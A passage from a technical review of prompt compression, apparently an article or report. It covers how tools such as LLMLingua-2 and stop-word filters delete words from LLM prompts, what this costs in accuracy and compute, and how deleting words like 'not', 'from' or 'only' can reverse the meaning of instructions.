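| LLMLingua-2 | about 50% | 90.0% |
| Random deletion | about 50% | 74.3% |
| LLMLingua-2 | about 33% | 85.7% |
| No passage | 0% | 70.3% |

The model could answer 70.3% of the questions without the passage, so the passage added 26.7 points. LLMLingua-2 preserved 88% of that gain at the mildest setting, and the stop-word program preserved 45%, less than random deletion did. The stop-word program also changed word forms, such as "running" to "run". The study didn't test this separately from deletion, so it may have caused some of the loss. At these settings, LLMLingua-2 did better than the stop-word program in six of the seven languages that allowed the comparison, all except Ukrainian.

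### Which words these tools delete

Even Chokshi's part-of-speech filter removed only about 35% of the tokens in ordinary prompts. A tool that removes half of the tokens must therefore delete many content words too, and LLMLingua at its strictest setting, which removes 95%, deletes mostly content words. These tools delete function words only when the small model finds them predictable enough.

Selective Context often keeps articles because spaCy's noun phrases include them. In one paper, it shortened "Due to the iteration of intelligent hardware" to "Due the iteration intelligent hardware", which keeps "the" but drops both prepositions. Elsewhere, it shortened a passage about models that "have to learn how to perform multiple tasks across different environments" to "have to how across", which keeps the first "to" but not the second, and "across" but not "different environments".

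LLMLingua can go wrong in the same way. In one example, the task was to count the fruits in a list of fruits and musical instruments. The shortened list read "a blackberry, a a ne a a a a". LLMLingua had deleted most of the fruits and kept the articles. When asked to restore the original, GPT-4 filled the gaps with an apple, a pear and a peach that were not in the original.

LLMLingua-2 comes closest to deleting function words, since GPT-4 mostly kept nouns, adjectives and numerals. In one transcript that it cut from 200 tokens to 98, the only function words left are the "you" in "thank you" and the "and a" in "three and a half years", which a stop-word list would have turned into "three half years". In another transcript, where a city clerk reports on a petition about medical marijuana businesses, LLMLingua-2 dropped the "to" before "submit" but kept the one before "voters". A stop-word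 list would have treated both the same way.

Some function words may also be safer to delete than others. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) tested the words that such tools omit most often by removing them one at a time. Removing "the" had almost no effect on question answering, while removing "a" made the answers worse. Removing the same word did more harm in long texts than in short ones.

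### Decisive words with low scores

Self-information measures how easily a model could guess a word if it knew a word was there, but after a deletion the reader often can't tell that anything is missing. "Send reminder to customer" plainly lacks its articles, so a model can put them back. In "if the customer has not paid", however, a small model might give "not" a probability of 0.5, or only 1 bit, because letters about unpaid bills are common. If a tool deletes "not", the remaining phrase reads as complete, so the large model has no cue to restore the word.

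LLMLingua-2 makes similar mistakes, though it doesn't use self-information. In the city clerk's transcript, the council was to "approve one of the following three alternative actions". The shortened version reads "approve three alternative actions", and when GPT-4 reconstructed the text, it wrote that the council could approve three. This reconstruction changes what the council was voting on, although Pan and colleagues take such reconstructions as a sign that no essential information was lost.

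Numbers can also be lost. The result of a calculation is easy to predict from the calculation, so LLMLingua deleted many of the digits in its worked examples. "330 / 3 = 110 groups of three pens" became "ese00 of three". This did little harm, because the examples only show the model how to reason and the question has its own numbers. In another test, a user asked GPT-3.5 to reformat a table of beam energies for a radiotherapy machine. It produced all 32 energies from the full prompt, but only 12 after LLMLingua had cut the prompt to about half. The first weight had also changed from 0.173E-04, a tiny fraction, to 173E04, which is more than a million.

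*CAVEWOMAN* gives a simpler example. In the GSM8K question about Janet's ducks, the ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and Janet eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. LLMLingua-2 at *r* = 0.5 shortened the middle part to "eats three breakfast bakes muffins". This removes the four eggs, so a model that reasons perfectly will get (16 − 3) × 2 = $26. Three models scored 20 to 35% on GSM8K questions shortened this way. *Lost in Compression* found that LLMLingua-2 kept only 61% of the tokens containing numbers when it cut English passages to a third of their length.

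The most striking failure in *CAVEWOMAN* was on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options, where the model has to answer with the letter of the right one. LLMLingua-2 at half retention deleted the labels "A:", "B:" and so on as unimportant. Accuracy fell to 6 to 7% on all three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B), while guessing would have given about 25%. The models presumably did worse than chance because they could not match letters to answers without the labels, and often may not have given a letter at all. A part-of-speech filter kept the labels.

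A classifier trained on council meetings could plausibly miss the importance of these labels, which hardly ever occur there. *CAVEWOMAN* also notes that LLMLingua-2 was made for long documents and worked examples, and that its own tests used the tool outside that purpose. Milder deletion helped, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 66% of GSM8K questions correctly when they kept 80% of their tokens. But anyone who applies such a tool to a whole prompt, including the question and its options, runs the same risk. LLMLingua's separate budgets offer some protection because they leave the question nearly intact.

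### What the scoring costs

A word list runs on any processor in a fraction of a second, while the scoring methods need an extra model and usually a graphics processor (GPU). Pan and colleagues measured all three on meeting transcripts of about 3,000 tokens:

| Method | Model that scores the words | GPU memory | Time per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Context | LLaMA-2-7B | 26.5 GB | about 16 s |
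| LLMLingua | LLaMA-2-7B | 16.6 GB | 1.5 to 2.9 s |
| LLMLingua-2 | XLM-RoBERTa-large | 2.1 GB | 0.4 to 0.5 s |

Li and colleagues report a much lower figure for Selective Context, 46 milliseconds for one paper's introduction. The transcripts are longer, but that can explain only a small part of the gap.

How much the extra model saves depends on the size of the large one. Jiang and colleagues assume that a 7-billion-parameter scorer needs 1/25 of the computation per token of a 175-billion-parameter model. When a prompt is cut to a fifth of its length, their scorer processes the equivalent of 1.6 times the original text, because it reads some parts more than once. The total is 1.6/25 + 1/5 = 0.264 of the original computation, of which scoring accounts for 0.064. The saving is smaller for a customer who rents a small, cheap model, because each deleted token saves less money while the scorer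 costs the same.

Scoring also takes time, which often cancels the gain in speed. Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, timed these tools in more than 30,000 runs. On a data-centre GPU, LLMLingua took up to 21 seconds to compress a 48,000-token prompt, and LLMLingua-2 took under 3 seconds. LLMLingua-2 took five times as long on a MacBook with an M1 Pro chip. With open models on the researchers' own machines, whole requests ran up to 18% faster when the prompt length, retention rate and hardware were well matched. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which run on the company's servers, there was no reliable gain, and long prompts often took more than twice as long as without compression.

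## How a model reads text without its function words

A large language model can usually understand a prompt without its function words, partly because the remaining content words rule out most other readings. "List reasons delay shipment" could mean "list the reasons for the delay in the shipment" or "list reasons to delay the shipment", but little else, and the rest of the conversation normally makes clear which one the user meant. Word order also helps. English uses it to show who does what to whom, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different meanings even without function words.

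The web pages that models train on also contain a lot of telegraphic text, such as headlines ("Storm shuts airport"), recipes ("bake 40 minutes"), classified advertisements, meeting notes and search queries. Predicting the next token in such text is much the same task as reading a shortened prompt.

A model can answer a prompt without first rebuilding the full sentence. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets the vector for one token take in information from the tokens before it. In the shipment example, the vector for "delay" can take in "list" and "reasons", and the vector for "shipment" can take in all three. The vector at the end of the prompt then determines the first token of the answer. Function words normally help the model combine information this way,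 but it can often do so without them.

A model can learn to tolerate gaps even if it never trains on damaged text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then blanked out or replaced some numbers and asked for the next one. With 40% of the numbers corrupted, their main model was right about half the time. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, the model did equally well with 90% corrupted.

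To locate the recovery, the researchers ran each model on a damaged number sequence and swapped in internal vectors from the clean version, one position at a time. In the first layer, a swap at a damaged position changed the result about 20 times as much as a swap at an intact one. A few layers later, swaps at intact positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost the whole effect came from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Five ordinary language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, showed the same shift. Number sequences are an easy test, because a few surviving numbers are enough to work out the rule. The blanks also stayed in place, whereas the gaps in telegraphic text close up.

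### Which words a model can restore

Some function words are much easier to guess than others. *TRIM* (Garrachón Ruiz, de la Rosa and Borrajo, 2024) ranks 127 English function words by how easily a model can fill them in. The aim was to save on output by having a large model write its answer without the easy words and a small, cheap model put them back.

Their program hides one function word in a paragraph and asks RoBERTa how probable each possible filler is. The score is the probability of the true word minus the probability of the best alternative:

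ΔP = P(true word) − P(best other word)

Suppose "on" is hidden in "the town lies ___ the coast", and RoBERTa gives "on" a probability of 0.80 and "along" 0.10. The score, ΔP, is the difference, 0.70. If "from" is hidden in "a letter came ___ the bank", and RoBERTa gives "from" 0.50 and "to" 0.35, the score is 0.15. ΔP uses the words on both sides of the gap, unlike the self-information scores in LLMLingua, and it is low when another word is also a strong candidate. The program averages each word's scores over 100,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and sorts the words by their averages.

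The researchers then trained T5, a small Google model, to restore the five easiest words, then the ten easiest, and so on up to 60. They settled on 25 words, which make up about 18% of the tokens, because longer lists saved hardly any more and the restored text kept getting worse.

For the final test, GPT-4o answered questions, wrote stories, and rewrote, summarized and translated passages. It produced each answer twice, once in full and once without the 25 words. Leaving them out cut the tokens by 19.4%. T5 then tried to restore the missing words without any markers showing where they had been. About 90% of the listed words in its output were right, and it recovered 82% of those in the full answers, for a combined F1 of 85.5%. The text's perplexity under the older model GPT-2 rose from 26 to 159 without the words and fell to 32 after T5 filled them in.

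The model therefore restored nearly one in five of the listed words incorrectly or not at all. Some of these errors are harmless, since "I work 9 till 5" means the same as "I work from 9 to 5", but the scores don't show how many changed the meaning. The result also applies only to words that the researchers chose because they were easy to restore. Their example of a hard one is the pronoun in "I went to the marathon in the city center". A reader of "went marathon city center" can restore "to", "the" and "in", but can't tell who went. Filtering with NLTK's stop-word list deletes the pronoun along with the other function words.

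TRIM is only indirect evidence about prompts, because T5 was trained on 100,000 examples of this kind of deletion. A model reading a telegraphic prompt has had no such training, although it is also hundreds of times larger.

### Usable information

In an earlier experiment, O'Connor and Andreas tried to measure how much of a text's usefulness to a model comes from its content words (*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, 2021). They worked with "usable information", the information that a given kind of model can actually extract from a text. They illustrate the idea with a scrambled (hashed) copy of a password. In principle, the copy identifies the password almost completely, because few passwords produce that string. But no efficient program can recover the password from it, so the copy is no use to a language model.

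To measure usable information, they trained three models to predict the next word: one that could see an extra stretch of earlier text, one that could not, and one that saw the same stretch after they had deleted some of its words. Let *L* be the average self-information of the true next token, so that a better prediction gives a lower *L*. The share of usable information lost to the deletion is then

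(L with deletions − L with full text) / (L without the text − L with full text)

Suppose *L* is 4.20 bits without the extra text, 4.10 with all of it, and 4.12 with only its nouns. The full text lowers *L* by 0.10 bits and the nouns alone lower it by 0.08, so keeping only the nouns loses 20% of the reduction.

The models had the same design as GPT-2 and were trained on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. They were given an extra 512 tokens of context, with some words deleted, followed by ordinary text. Over the first 256 tokens of that text, keeping only the nouns in the extra context lost 20% of its usable information, and keeping only the nouns and verbs lost 13%. Keeping only the function words lost far more. Over the next 256 tokens, models given only the content words predicted slightly better than models given the full context. The researchers suspect this is because the shorter context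 left less irrelevant detail to memorize in training.

Word order mattered more than grammar. Shuffling all the words of the stretch removed 41% of the usable information for the nearer tokens and 84% for the further ones. Shuffling only within groups of three words removed 14% and 41%. Telegraphic text keeps the original word order, so this evidence suggests it also keeps much of the usable information in distant text.

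These percentages make deletion look better than it is. Each model had trained on text with the same words deleted. When the researchers deleted words only at test time, as people who shorten prompts do, the losses were much larger. There was also little information to lose, since lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. And the models were predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article, a task that a list of the article's nouns helps with. O'Connor and Andreas warn that question answering might give very different results.

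### What function words do inside a model

Function words tend to mark the edges of phrases. "The" signals that a noun is coming, and "in" starts a phrase that gives a place or time. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) analysed 186 languages and found that in the typical language 95% of function words appear at the edge of a phrase, compared with 58% of content words.

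Researchers trained small GPT-2 models on different versions of English Wikipedia and tested them on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Models trained on normal English scored 72.7%, compared with 60.7% for models trained on text without articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs.

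In a second experiment, the researchers took the models trained on normal English and interfered with the function words in the test sentences. In one version they blocked all attention to and from those words, leaving an empty slot for each. In the other they deleted the words. Deletion lowered the scores more, which means that a function word's position is useful to the model even when its identity is hidden. An empty slot still marks where a phrase begins or ends, and deleting the word to save a token removes that marker.

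Grammar tests probably exaggerate the damage, because they measure the structure that function words mark. A model can fail to detect that "barks" is wrong and still identify that some dogs made a noise. The models were also very small by current standards.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found that function words also store information about the text before them. They trained a copy of the model to reconstruct all the preceding text from a single token's internal vectors. A lower error implies that the token holds more of the earlier text. Articles and other determiners had the lowest errors, together with punctuation marks, while nouns had some of the highest, and this held across several families of open models. A word like "the" has little meaning of its own to store, which may leave more room in its vectors for information about the earlier text.

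If these tokens hold the context, deleting them should lower a model's scores. The researchers tested this with four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on BABILong, which hides facts in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With the full text, the models scored 36 to 43% on MMLU and 37 to 42% on BABILong. The table shows the range of score drops across the four models.

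| Deleted | Points lost on MMLU | Points lost on BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 0.6 to 1.5 | none to 3.4 |
| Punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Stop words and punctuation that GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |
| All stop words | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| All stop words and punctuation | 4.0 to 7.9 | 4.4 to 9.8 |

Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell 6.5 points, from 43.0% to 36.5%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Even GPT-4o's careful selection reduced performance in every case.

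However, the table is weaker evidence for the storage theory. Determiners are among the best at holding context, yet deleting articles did the least harm on MMLU and usually on BABILong, where one model lost nothing. Deleting whole stop-word lists, which include words like "before" and "not", caused the larger losses. A model can presumably also store context in the remaining tokens.

The effect also seems to vary between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, interfered with punctuation tokens inside three models. GPT-2 depended on them in several layers, a DeepSeek model much less, and Google's Gemma not at all. A result about commas in one small model may therefore not hold for the model that will read the prompt.

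### Misspelled, shuffled and missing words

Much of the evidence that models can read damaged text comes from misspelled or shuffled input, which keeps every word in some form, whereas deletion removes words entirely. For this reason, *perturber* (2026), a software service that damages text in controlled ways to test models, treats typos and stop-word removal as separate operations. A typo splits a common word into rare tokens, while removing stop words leaves familiar tokens whose grammatical relations may be unclear.

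The best-known result on misspelling comes from *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), which scrambled all the letters within each word of recent news sentences, so that "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". GPT-4 removed 95% of the character errors when restoring such sentences. It also answered questions from the scrambled text, keeping 87.8% of the benefit that readable text gave over random letters. Weaker models struggled. On mathematics problems with fully scrambled questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%. The scrambling always left numbers intact and kept all the letters of each word.

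Researchers partly understand how models read scrambled words. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Word Form Matters* that models rely mainly on the scrambled word's form rather than its context, and that particular parts of the attention mechanism specialize in processing that form. A deleted word has no form, so the model has only the context to work from.

Newer models are less robust to ordinary typos than GPT-4's performance suggests. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character per word in 10% of the words across four tests of reading, common sense and mathematics. When they replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Adding filler such as "um" or "you know" had almost no effect, so prompt length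 does not explain the drop.

The researchers trace the damage to the rare tokens that typos produce, which attract more attention than they should. Spell-checking the prompt first did not reliably help. Damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures on GSM8K, because a model can't recover them from the rest of the problem. This probably explains much of the contrast with Cao and colleagues' results, since they left the numbers unchanged.

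Shuffling whole words does surprisingly little harm on some tasks but ruins performance on others. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three open models work out problems in writing, shuffled all the words of that reasoning, and made each model answer immediately.

| Model | Competition mathematics: original → shuffled | Programming: original → shuffled |
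|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 (32 billion parameters) | 78.0% → 77.7% | 55.9% → 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 91.3% → 62.2% | 50.3% → 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) | 88.7% → 89.7% | 63.5% → 27.2% |

The mathematics scores are less impressive than they look because the reasoning usually contains the final answer, so the model only has to find a number. When the researchers hid all the digits, accuracy dropped to zero. A program is useless with its words in the wrong order. Shuffling tokens instead of whole words ruined the mathematics scores too, which suggests that whole words are the smallest pieces models can use out of order.

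Measurements inside models also show that word order matters, though only after the first few layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) scored how similarly two models represent the same sentences, with higher scores meaning more alike. The score was 0.47 for intact sentences and 0.44 when one of the models read a paraphrase, but 0.22 when it read the same words scrambled. In the first layer, scrambling made almost no difference. The early layers seem to represent which words are present, and the later ones how they fit together. Telegraphic text keeps the remaining words in order but gives the later layers fewer clues to how they fit together.

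Garg and Beck compared several ways of corrupting text, using science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. At equal rates, deleting words did the most damage, and replacing them with function words did about as much. Scrambling the letters inside words was milder, and inserting irrelevant sentences was the mildest. Garg and Beck chose the words at random, so they deleted nouns and verbs as well as articles, and deleting only function words should do less harm. The similar damage from replacement also suggests that words like "of" and "the" add little.

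A simple classifier could also predict, before their models wrote anything, whether the answer would be wrong. It used only the first layer's output for the damaged prompt, and its average score was 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tenth of prompts it rated riskiest contained between 16% and 33% of the failures. A developer running an open model could use this to send the full prompt whenever the short one looked likely to fail, but companies that sell access to their models don't normally expose these internal vectors.

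Ungrammatical prompts are a milder problem. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) added seven patterns of realistic user errors to translation requests for six models. The errors made the models worse at following instructions but did not much reduce translation quality, and most of them mattered less than the initial choice of prompt. These results suggest shortening the instructions less than the material they apply to, as Defra's "Oreo" arrangement does. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested prompts in non-native English and found that the models' replies largely did not copy the users' mistakes, although they tended to match the prompts' vocabulary richness and organization.

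### Right answers without reading

A model that answers correctly from a damaged text may not have needed the text. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) examined this possibility with eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. In their main task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither.

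The writers of MNLI, the standard test of this kind, often made a contradiction by adding "not", "no" or "never", so a simple program that sees only the second sentence gets 54% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Deleting function words removes these clues, and the score then drops even if the model understood the sentences perfectly.

To get around this, the researchers collected 368 new sentence pairs, mostly based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Of these, 148 avoided the giveaways. When seven of the models read those 148 pairs with only the nouns and verbs left, they kept 62 to 74% of their advantage over guessing. Accuracy for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B fell from 97% to about 79%. Deleting only the nouns hurt all seven models more, leaving 37 to 57% of the advantage. On the new pairs in MNLI's style, the models kept only 42 to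 59% when reading nouns and verbs, because the deletions had removed the giveaways too. The set is small, and a single volunteer checked the label for most pairs, but the pattern held for all seven models.

A model's prior knowledge can hide the damage from deleting words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took yes/no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages, and shortened only the passages. With only nouns and verbs left, the models kept 83 to 96% of their advantage over guessing. But they kept 64 to 89% with no passage at all, because their training had already covered much of the biology. A company that tests deletion on questions about its own unpublished documents should expect larger losses than BioASQ shows.

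## When a deleted word carried the meaning

Deleting function words can reduce two sentences with different meanings to the same words, and a model with no prior knowledge of the subject has only those words to answer from. Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, analysed the story of Cinderella as 1,100 people had typed it from memory. About half of the words were stop words, and the researchers kept them all. They explained this with two sentences that differ only in their stop words. In one, Cinderella looks for a slipper that is hidden in the castle. In the other, she looks at a slipper that is hidden by it. Without stop words, both become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle".

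If a user asks whether Cinderella has seen the slipper yet, the correct answer is no for one original and yes for the other. A model that reads only the shortened sentence can't tell which original it came from, so either answer will be wrong for one of them.

### A ceiling for every model

Call the shortened prompt *y*, and count everything else the model can read as part of it. Several originals may lie behind the same *y*. Let P(a | y) be the share of them for which *a* is the right answer. Then

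accuracy on y ≤ the largest value of P(a | y)

because a model can do no better than always give the answer that is right most often. When two readings are equally common, the ceiling is 50%.

Suppose a bank's assistant receives 1,000 requests that all shorten to "move $500 savings checking". In 700 of them the customer wants to move the money out of savings, and in the other 300 into it. Given only those words, the best possible model always takes the money out of savings, so it is right 70% of the time and gets all 300 of the other requests wrong. A model that randomly took money out of savings 70% of the time, to match the customers, would be right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

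A larger model has the same limit, because the missing information isn't in the prompt. It could reply with a question to the customer about which account to use, but that takes another exchange, and the model must first detect that the prompt has two readings.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. If those 1,000 requests are 5% of everything the assistant receives and it handles the rest perfectly, its overall accuracy is still 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 98.5%, even though 300 transfers go in the wrong direction.

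### Five pairs of instructions

Each row of this table has two instructions that shorten to the same string.

| Original instructions | What is left of both | Rules that cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Move $500 from savings to checking / to savings from checking | move $500 savings checking | NLTK list, part-of-speech filter |
| Applicants need a passport and a birth certificate / or a birth certificate | applicants need passport birth certificate | NLTK list, part-of-speech filter |
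| Restart the server before the backup / after the backup | restart server backup | NLTK list, part-of-speech filter |
| The seller must replace faulty parts / may replace faulty parts | seller replace faulty parts | part-of-speech filter, deletion of auxiliary verbs |
| Give a refund if the box arrived damaged / only if the box arrived damaged | give refund box arrived damaged | NLTK list, part-of-speech filter |

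Deleting only the articles keeps all five pairs apart.

With both prepositions deleted from the transfer request, most readers would probably take the account named first as the source, so a customer who wrote "to savings from checking" would get the opposite of what they asked for. The rest of the prompt may prevent this, for example by mentioning that the savings account is empty. Keeping one preposition would also be enough, since "move $500 from savings checking" has only one sensible reading. A tool that scores words by self-information may well keep "from" and delete "to" here, because "to" is easy to predict after "from savings".

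The passport rule is harder to recover. Two nouns in a row look like a list of requirements, so a model will tend to read "and" and turn away applicants who brought only one document. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023) ran into the same difficulty in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax*, where they trained small models on novels without function words to compare the models with brain scans of people listening to an audiobook. They list as a limitation that such a model can't distinguish "A or B" from "A and B", and that deleting pronouns removes the subjects and objects of some verbs. They wanted to keep the meaning these words add while removing the grammar, but saw no clear way to do it. Sometimes a neighbouring word helps. The NLTK list includes "both" but not "either", so "either a passport or a birth certificate"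 keeps the word "either", which suggests a choice.

When "before" or "after" is deleted, a model can often infer the missing word from general knowledge. It will read "wash hands eating" correctly because people wash their hands before they eat. General knowledge doesn't resolve "restart server backup", since an administrator might sensibly want either order.

The NLTK list keeps "must" and "may" but deletes "should" and "can", so "staff should report faults" and "staff can report faults" both become "staff report faults". Chokshi's narrower rule, which deletes only articles and auxiliary verbs, keeps the words that distinguish the other four pairs but removes modals. It is therefore a poor choice for contracts and policies, where often a sentence's main purpose is to state whether something is required or permitted, and nothing nearby repeats it.

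The refund rule shows that protecting one word may not be enough. "Give a refund if the box arrived damaged" grants refunds for damaged boxes and leaves other cases open. "Give a refund only if the box arrived damaged" rules out refunds for undamaged boxes but doesn't guarantee them for damaged ones, since there may be other conditions. A filter that protects "if" would have kept the condition in the earlier billing instruction, but it reduces both refund rules to "give refund if box arrived damaged". In conversation, people often say "if" when they mean "only if", so losing "only" may do no harm there, but a model applying the rule to an undamaged box needs the company's original wording.

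Researchers were using similar pairs to test language models well before anyone shortened prompts to save money. *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2019) introduced nine test sets with 3,544 human-labelled examples. In some of them, changing one function word reverses what follows from a sentence, which shows that the word matters to the meaning. For example, "With a single jerk the man's head tore free" implies that the head tore free from a single jerk, but not that it tore free without one.

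A part-of-speech filter deletes both "from" and "without", because both are prepositions, unless the developer has listed "without" as a negation. Filtering with the NLTK stopword list deletes "from" but not "without", so the distinction survives. It does worse with amounts, because the list includes "more", "most" and "than" but not "less" or "least". "More than 300,000" becomes "300,000" and "at most five" becomes "five", so both look like exact figures. "Less than 300,000" becomes "less 300,000" and "at least five" becomes "least five", which a reader can still work out.

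Changing articles did less damage in Kim and colleagues' work. Swapping a single "the" for "a" usually left a sentence sounding natural, though it often changed the meaning somewhat. They therefore altered only sentences in which the same article appeared several times.

### Protecting words and protecting passages

The ceiling applies to the whole prompt, so any clue to the right reading raises it. If 95 of every 100 prompts that contain "restart server backup" also mention that the backup needs a freshly started server, the model will rarely misread the phrase. Ordinary conversation usually supplies such clues, but a shortened passage may have lost them. The passo.uno blog post *You can write in LLMese, but you don’t have to* (2026) describes a case from the 2025 paper on the QUITO-X compressor. LLMLingua had kept "barn" and "farmhouse" but deleted "near", and the model then gave the wrong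 answer about where a cat lived.

A developer can also put the decisive words on a list of exceptions. Consider the instruction "Refund the customer only if the item is unopened and the request arrived before the end of the month." It has 19 words, and the NLTK list deletes 11 of them:

refund customer item unopened request arrived end month

Protecting "only", "if", "and" and "before" gives a version that is longer but still correct:

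refund customer only if item unopened and request arrived before end month

The saving falls from 58% of the words to 37%, which is a modest price for keeping the conditions.

Besides using a list of exceptions, Chokshi's program ends with a check that restores a missing question word or question mark if the original prompt was a question. It has no equivalent check for conditions, and Chokshi observes that an occasional dropped connective does the most damage in mathematics.

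No short list of protected words covers every case. Few people would think to protect "for" and "at", but without them "look for the slipper" and "look at the slipper" become identical. English also uses prepositions to complete verbs, so "turn on the pump" and "turn off the pump" both become "turn pump", and "opt in" and "opt out" both become "opt". If the developer protects "on", "off", "in" and "out", the program also keeps them where they only mark a place or date, as in "in March". The list of protected words grows until the program deletes little besides articles, "of" and some forms of "be".

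A more practical safeguard is to shorten only the material between the instructions and the question, as in Defra's "Oreo" arrangement. The ceiling argument supports this. A question is short, and any of its words may decide the answer, while a long document usually repeats its main facts, only a few of which matter to the question. This arrangement would have prevented the 300 wrong transfers, because the model would have received the customer's full request.

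This works less well when the background material is itself a set of rules. In passo.uno's test, a manual for an invented software product requires a component called the Lantern to reject a "Twine", a kind of signed message, if an operator sends it "directly" to the Lantern's command line. Twines from the scheduler are fine. LLMLingua-2 shortened the rule to "operator sends Twine reject VG4032", where VG4032 is the error code. This removed the condition, the obligation and "directly", and the remaining words could equally describe an operator who sends a Twine in order to reject something.

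### Telegraph English

Deletion can only produce a text made of the original tokens in their original order. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) uses this restriction to work out the best that any deletion method could achieve, considering only the texts that remain after some tokens are removed. A program that rewrites a text can replace a connective with something shorter instead of dropping it.

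*Telegraph English* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 40 symbols, each with one fixed meaning. An arrow (→) marks a cause or a flow, a double arrow (⇒) marks logical implication, and ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". VS marks a contrast, and other signs mean "therefore", "because", "approximately" and "not equal". The symbols make four of the five pairs easy to tell apart. SAVINGS→CHECKING has a direction, PASSPORT∧BIRTH-CERTIFICATE differs from PASSPORT∨BIRTH-CERTIFICATE, and DAMAGED⇒REFUND means "if" while REFUND⇒DAMAGED means "only if". The full set also has symbols for modality, which would cover "must" and "may". "Before" and "after" could stay as words.

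The grammar has four principles, in order of priority:

1. The rewriter may drop no information unless the reader can infer it from what remains.
2. Each line contains exactly one claim, step, event or question.
3. Text is in capital letters, except where case carries information, as in names and program code.
4. The text should shrink to about a fifth of its length where this is feasible, but correctness comes first.

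Tags such as PAST: and LIKELY: replace longer phrases about time and certainty. A line may have at most three symbols in a row, because even GPT-4 had trouble following longer chains. OpenAI's o4-mini does the rewriting, with the full 430-line specification as its instructions. It must work in six passes: identifying concepts, claims and relations, removing repetition, and checking numbers and then citations. It must also review its output against a 12-point checklist before returning it.

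The worked example is a sentence about a study by Johnson and colleagues. It reports that applying machine learning to medical diagnostics raised early detection rates by 27.5% and cut false positives by approximately 12% compared with traditional methods. In Telegraph English it becomes the following line, plus a short tag for the citation:

ML→MEDICAL-DIAGNOSTICS: EARLY-DETECTION+27.5% ∧ FALSE-POSITIVE-12%

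The example keeps the connectives but drops "approximately" and the comparison with traditional methods. The grammar has symbols for both, so the example breaks its own first principle.

Arbuzov and colleagues report a saving of 54 tokens, from 68 to 14, which is too high. The original has 38 words and takes roughly 50 tokens. The short version takes at least 23 with cl100k_base, the tokenizer they use for their measurements, because it always separates the numbers from the percent signs and most of the punctuation. The true count is probably higher, since words in capitals often split into several tokens. The sentence therefore shrinks by about half at best.

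### Accuracy with Telegraph English

For the main experiment, the researchers split 339 documents from LongBench-v2, a collection of long texts for testing models, into 4,081 pieces of at most 1,000 words. They rewrote each piece in Telegraph English and also shortened it with LLMLingua-2, the classifier that deletes words it labels unimportant. GPT-4.1 wrote a question about the main point of each piece, with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. Each correct answer was a paraphrase, so a model couldn't find it just by matching words.

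A second set of 801 questions covers details that shortening is likely to destroy, such as precise figures, conditions and exceptions. Its wrong answers are close to the correct ones, for example 4.3% where the text has 4.8%.

Arbuzov and colleagues describe Telegraph English and LLMLingua-2 as having matched compression, and Telegraph English scored higher in every comparison. But it kept 58.5% of the tokens on average, while LLMLingua-2 kept 50%, so the model had about 17% more tokens to work with when it read Telegraph English.

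A rough correction is to assume that LLMLingua-2's accuracy rises in a straight line from its score at 50% to its score with the full text. The last column of the table gives the estimate at 58.5%.

| Questions | Model | Full text | Telegraph English | LLMLingua-2, 50% kept | LLMLingua-2, estimate at 58.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main points | GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
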